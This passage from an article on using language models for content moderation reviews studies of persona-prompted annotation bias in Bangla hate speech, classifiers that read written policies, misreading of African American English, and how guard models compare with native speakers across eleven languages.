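Developers can also tell a model to label text as a particular kind of person, perhaps to get a diverse panel without hiring one. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested how this affects the labels chosen by 17 models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1. They collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful, and asked the models to choose among six labels. They gave each model an identity in the prompt, such as "Female", and counted how often the label changed when they switched to the opposite identity.

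GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its label in 31% of cases when the prompt described a journalist rather than a non-journalist. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its label in under 1% of cases when the description switched between "Female" and "Not Female".

Hasan and colleagues treat any change in labels as bias, which is reasonable if the model is meant to apply one fixed standard. But real annotators from different groups sometimes disagree, and a simulated panel whose members never disagreed would be pointless. Still, a change in nearly a third of labels because the simulated annotator is a journalist seems too large to reflect how journalists read, and some of it may be random variation.

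Stability is also a poor indicator of quality. Qwen was stable but usually disagreed with the human labels when its assigned identity was female, with an F1 score of only about 0.41 out of 1. The accuracy figures are uncertain, because the paper reports an F1 of about 0.44 for one DeepSeek model in one test of gender-related comments and above 0.75 for the same model in another.

The models' explanations did not help identify wrong labels. Hasan's team asked each model to justify its label, and most justifications closely resembled the ones people had written, even from models that often chose the wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that their similarity measures tend to score almost everything highly. Still, moderators can't rely on a fluent explanation as a sign that the label is right.

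### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some recent classifiers take a platform's written policy as input along with each post and label whether the post breaks it. The platform can then change its definition of toxicity by editing the policy instead of relabelling thousands of tweets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) works this way, as do Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open-weight models from Meta and Google.

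When a language model labels posts according to a written policy, bias against African American English (AAE) can come from the policy or from how the model interprets the post. If the policy bans vulgar language, the model should flag "I saw his ass yesterday" even if it understands the sentence perfectly. If the policy bans only insults, the result depends on whether the model takes "his ass" for an insult or for "him", and that depends on what it learned about AAE in training. A platform could add a line to the policy explaining the construction, but it would have to know in advance which constructions the model misreads.

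A better policy may not always change how a model labels text. In Wang and Song's tests, adding a definition of hate speech didn't significantly help the models that missed hate against women. In Hasan's study, the wording and detail of the instructions greatly affected some models but hardly affected others, so a platform would have to test each new version of its policy.

Hartmann's team raise the different objection that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that platforms track prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked its models. A platform could change a sentence in its prompt and flag much more AAE the next day, and outsiders would see only the result. If platforms published each version of the policy, critics could at least see what had changed.

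A prompt can also include facts about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, which Perspective's scores did not take into account. Hartmann's team want future tools to accept this information, and to report when it is missing instead of scoring the text as if context didn't matter. They warn that collecting this information means holding more personal data about the people whom abuse and moderation errors already hurt most.

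Newer classifiers seem to be better on average, but not for everyone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a simple keyword list to two current guard models (language models trained to screen text). The test cases contrasted, for example, a slur used as an attack with the same slur used in solidarity. The researchers compared how well each system ranked harmful cases above harmless ones with how accurately a single native speaker judged them. The system was reliably worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

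The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. The study also exposes a weakness in counting false positives, the measure that most research on AAE relies on. A system that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it. If researchers report only false positives, that system can seem to treat the language's speakers most fairly, even though it gives them the least protection. The study compares languages, so it doesn't show how guard models treat AAE.
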